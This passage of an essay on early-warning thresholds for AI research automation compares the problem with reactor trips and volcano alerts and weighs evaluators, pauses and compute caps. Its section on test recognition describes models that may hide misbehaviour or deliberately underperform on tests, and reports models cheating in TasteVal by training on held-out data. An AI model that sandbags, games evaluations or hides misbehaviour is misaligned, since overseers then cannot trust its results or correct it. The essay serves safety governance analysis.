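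The TasteVal tasks also give quick feedback, which a lot of research does not. The think tank IFP warns that gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work. It also describes a more open-ended project on an unsolved problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar time. But that project still had a score to improve, which much research lacks.

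Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Writing code is only part of research, so this does not mean that progress is eight times as fast.

Forecasts differ widely. METR used a simple model, which IFP cites, to estimate that AI would do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP adds that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate.

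Others expect very little time to respond. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) takes METR's findings as a sign that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028, which would leave six to 12 months to slow down or pause. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue.

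The evidence for a speed-up is good for tasks with clear goals. The data are too noisy and cover too short a period to show whether the pace will keep rising as in the first column of the illustration, but a warning scheme has to work even if the pace does keep rising.

### Warning without a known danger point

Nobody has calculated a danger point for automated research, and IFP finds the risks hard to evaluate on existing evidence. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop the car, not just slow down.

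But when growth speeds itself up, the right warning level can depend more on the response time than on the danger point. In the illustration, a response would have to begin at these paces:

| Response time | Danger point at 3× | Danger point at 10× | No finite danger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2× | 4.4× | 8× |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 2.9× | 4× |
| 12 months | 1.2× | 1.7× | 2× |
| 24 months | Before the acceleration | Before the acceleration | 1× |

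People who disagreed about whether the danger was at 3× or 10× would still begin a one-year response between 1.2× and 1.7×. A law that took two years would be too late in either case unless work on it had begun before the acceleration did. These figures depend on the assumed 0.5, so the method replaces one unknown with another, but people can at least try to measure the new one, which is how quickly the pace is rising.

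A level as low as 1.2× would produce many false alarms, so the first response has to be mild. IFP proposes that when a company passes a threshold, it should have incentives to move computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated research. Those resources could go to safety, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. A false alarm that led to this shift would do much less harm than one that halted research.

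IFP also thinks concrete thresholds could help people with different expectations compromise. Someone who doubts that AI research will speed up much gives up little by accepting limits that apply only if it does.

### Responses that stay slow

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Half of the progress happens in about the last three months, and Gan assigns three-quarters of the risk of catastrophe to those months. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Progress speeds up partly because Gan assumes that research with the same chips becomes ten times as fast over the period.

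A government that began to respond at the halfway point would have three months. The first H1N1 vaccine was ready about five months after WHO defined the strain, even though manufacturers had been making flu vaccine for decades.

The older practice suggests that making decisions beforehand can save time. A reactor trip is fast partly because engineers settled the details years earlier. A developer could likewise write down which training runs it would stop at each warning level and who would stop them. Deciding during an emergency would then take almost no time, though stopping the runs might still be slow.

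AI could also speed up parts of the response, such as searching logs for signs of sabotage. But Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because its results are harder to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper estimates that other human researchers would agree on 77 per cent. If AI is better at running experiments than at judging which safety research is worthwhile, it may speed up the hazard more than the response.

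### Readings that come late

METR's study of Anthropic's pace took eleven weeks. In the illustration, a team that began such a study when the pace was 2× would report its results when the pace was already 2.5×.

Measuring progress over a shorter period reveals changes sooner but makes it easier to mistake a single jump for a trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the large jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview and suggests it may be temporary if Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power for that model. Later models would then improve more slowly, though perhaps still faster than before the jump.

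A reactor's period trip is the closest precedent for a warning based on the rate of growth. It works because instruments can measure the period within seconds. For AI, different measurements can support different conclusions about whether there has been any acceleration. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests showed a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

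A rate trigger is therefore more useful for AI if it has two stages. A month or two of fast progress could start an investigation, which does little harm if the jump proves temporary. Disruptive measures could wait for a longer measurement or a different kind of evidence, such as a trial of how much faster researchers work with the new model.

Companies can also act on what they expect from models they have not yet finished. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would include mandatory risk assessments. Under the wording quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to complete one each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Eli Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports this requirement.

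An assessment at the start of training has to rely on a forecast, and outsiders could not check the one behind Anthropic's declaration in November. Companies could give their forecasts to an outside evaluator before training begins, and the evaluator could publish how wrong each forecast was once the model was finished. After a few models, people would know how far to trust each company's predictions and how much extra margin to allow.

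### No past disasters to learn from

Researchers tested meningitis thresholds on 174 districts, and Winson and colleagues compared volcanic alerts with 194 eruptions. Automated AI research has not yet caused a catastrophe that researchers could use to set its threshold, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the warning.

Reactor engineers tested the parts of the system separately instead of waiting for a long series of meltdowns. They measured, for example, how far an instrument drifts between calibrations and how quickly the protection system acts. An AI developer can likewise time how long it takes to withdraw a model from every research team, or give evaluators an old model whose effect on research is already known and check whether they estimate that effect correctly.

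Drills can also reveal problems that nobody had thought of. Anthropic has promised to keep each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days. Lifland welcomes this partly because it gives the company practice at slowing down.

These tests would show whether the instruments and procedures work, but not whether 2× or 3× is dangerous. For now, that judgement will have to rest on argument, as it did at Pinatubo, where scientists had no earlier measurements but still gave a useful warning.

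### Models that may recognise a test

Unlike a volcano, an AI model might behave differently because it is being watched. Chan and colleagues point out that models could try to hide misbehaviour, which would make it hard to tell whether they were becoming safer. A model that deliberately did badly on tests of research ability would also make automation seem less advanced than it was, which could delay the warning.

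Models can distort a measurement in the other direction by cheating. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on data that the rules reserved for checking the results. An AI auditor examined every attempt, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand each violation it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the official answers from four of the latest models, including Opus 5.5.

But the auditor was itself built on Opus 5.5. If that model fails to recognise a certain kind of cheating, it could make the same mistake both as a contestant and as an auditor. Technicians at Beaver Valley had a similar problem when they used the same voltmeter to calibrate an instrument and to check it. Using another company's model as a second auditor would help, although models trained on similar data may still share some blind spots.

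Safeguards can also leave gaps in the test results. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and found that leaving the task out for every model barely changed the scores.

Using different kinds of evidence is the best protection, as it is in a reactor. A model might do badly on a test on purpose, but its effect on how quickly a company finishes real projects would be harder to hide. Staff interviews, computing records and trials with human researchers would each fail in different ways. If the results conflict, evaluators should investigate why rather than just average them.

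### A company that declares its own warning

A developer that declares a threshold met may have to slow down work it wants to do, so it has a reason to prefer a favourable reading when the evidence is close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes one example, in which Anthropic expressed more certainty in the public version of its August report than in the private one. Fortune (2026) judged that an overhaul of Anthropic's policy had left the company much less constrained by its own rules.

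Nuclear plants also have a stake in avoiding an emergency, and their own staff decide whether to declare one. But the staff apply a written list of conditions that outsiders have reviewed, and most of these conditions leave little room for interpretation. AI thresholds leave much more room, so it matters more who applies them.

Amodei wants the law to require *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They would assess whether a company's risk controls are adequate and work as described. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some.

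This goes well beyond ordinary pre-release testing. When METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 in September, it had access to the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

Embedded evaluators can see internal models and records, so they should notice sooner when a warning level is crossed. But access does not give them authority. In METR's October study, the company could still remove confidential evidence from the published version, and it alone decided when to declare its threshold met.

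A small change would fix part of this. Embedded evaluators could publish their own verdict on each threshold ("met", "not met" or "too close to tell"), and the company would have a week to act or explain why it disagreed. METR was already free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, so a one-line verdict should reveal few secrets. Evaluators would still need secure funding and a right to stay, because otherwise a company could replace evaluators whose verdicts it disliked.

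### Rivals who carry on

If one AI company stops, its rivals can carry on and may overtake it, whereas shutting down one reactor does not make another more dangerous. Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Gan's model suggests that a leader may be able to stop for longer than its lead before a rival catches up. In the main scenario, the second country is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the second country has fewer and fewer ideas left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. But if it had as many chips as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

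The model also shows a problem with agreements in which both countries pause. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that broke the agreement could advance. After two years, the gap between the countries is the same size, but the follower could catch up in less than six months instead of 12, which more than halves the time to respond to cheating.

In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep such an agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling the cost means the agreement cannot hold even at the start. Warning levels for a pause would therefore have to become stricter over time, even if neither country's AI improved.

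A company that paused alone could limit its risk. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer stop its capability research and move the staff to safety work and products, then resume the research if no other company followed. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals were responding. Announcing a review date at the start would make it harder for the company to resume early or put off the decision.

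Lifland prefers a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This is a much larger step than any company has promised, but unlike a reactor's shutdown procedure, it also depends on what rivals do.

### Do chips slow AI research as delayed neutrons slow a reactor?

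AI research has slow steps that might limit its pace, as delayed neutrons limit how fast a reactor's power rises. Training a large model and running experiments take time and chips, however quickly the researchers think.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued that automating researchers' work would be useful but would not by itself produce enormous progress. In the same article, Davidson called the shortage of computing power the strongest objection to a runaway loop, but worried that AI might get round it by streamlining experiments or making software more efficient.

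The TasteVal results give some support to Davidson's worry. A model that needs half as many chip-hours to reach a given result in effect doubles the supply of chips for that kind of experiment. The supply is also growing, and Gan's scenario assumes it doubles every six months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

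The comparison with a reactor fails here. The share of neutrons that arrive late depends on the fuel, and engineers can calculate it. But nobody knows how much computing AI research will need once AI is choosing the experiments, and the amount may keep falling, so a developer should not count on a shortage of chips to give it time.

People could still deliberately slow AI research by limiting chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects that if models could fully improve themselves, the available computing power would almost entirely determine the pace of improvement. Lifland and his colleagues favour capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. They think this is more promising than Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

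A cap on computing power would have to be severe to slow research much. In Gan's model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of computing power, so halving it would mean removing three-quarters of the research chips. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from ordinary customer use, and better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit.

### Making each new model wait

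Amodei's proposed law would deliberately make companies wait for the first 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic's own 14-day version is an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time.

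Two groups have estimated how much time the waits would gain:

| Wait for each model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's median estimates. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sets of estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Häggström's calculation for the 14-day wait is simpler. If six more generations of Claude separate us from a point of no return, waiting 14 days for each gains 6 × 14 = 84 days.

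All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The wait that Amodei calls a "control rod" is more like an attempt to add delayed neutrons. Delayed neutrons keep a reactor controllable only while the reaction depends on them, but AI research can continue without the newest model.

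The delay would be shorter still if companies could avoid the rule. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might split one large advance into several small ones. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that every improvement is delayed. A rule could prevent such splitting by comparing each new model with the best one researchers were using 90 days earlier, instead of with the one just before it.

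Anthropic has also postponed a large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The wait looks more useful as time to respond than as a way to slow AI down. Fourteen days is just enough for the ten business days of testing METR had with Opus 5.5, and 90 days is enough for a study as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Evaluators could finish testing a model before it began to speed up the research they were trying to measure.

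A fixed wait also has a stronger effect as progress speeds up. At the normal pace, a 60-day wait keeps researchers up to 60 days of progress behind the newest model. At three times that pace, the same wait keeps them behind by up to what would normally be 180 days of progress. The fuel in TRIGA reactors similarly slows the reaction more as power rises. The effect would be smaller for AI if the older model were already good enough to do most of the work.

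The wait could end when an independent evaluator agreed that the model was safe to use, instead of on a fixed date. A late report or a divided panel would then keep the new model out of AI research, just as a power failure at a reactor makes the control rods drop. The WHO committee's split in January 2020 had the opposite effect and left the alert unchanged. A slow or overcautious evaluator could hold up useful work, so the company would need a right to appeal, but the model would stay out of AI research until the appeal was decided.
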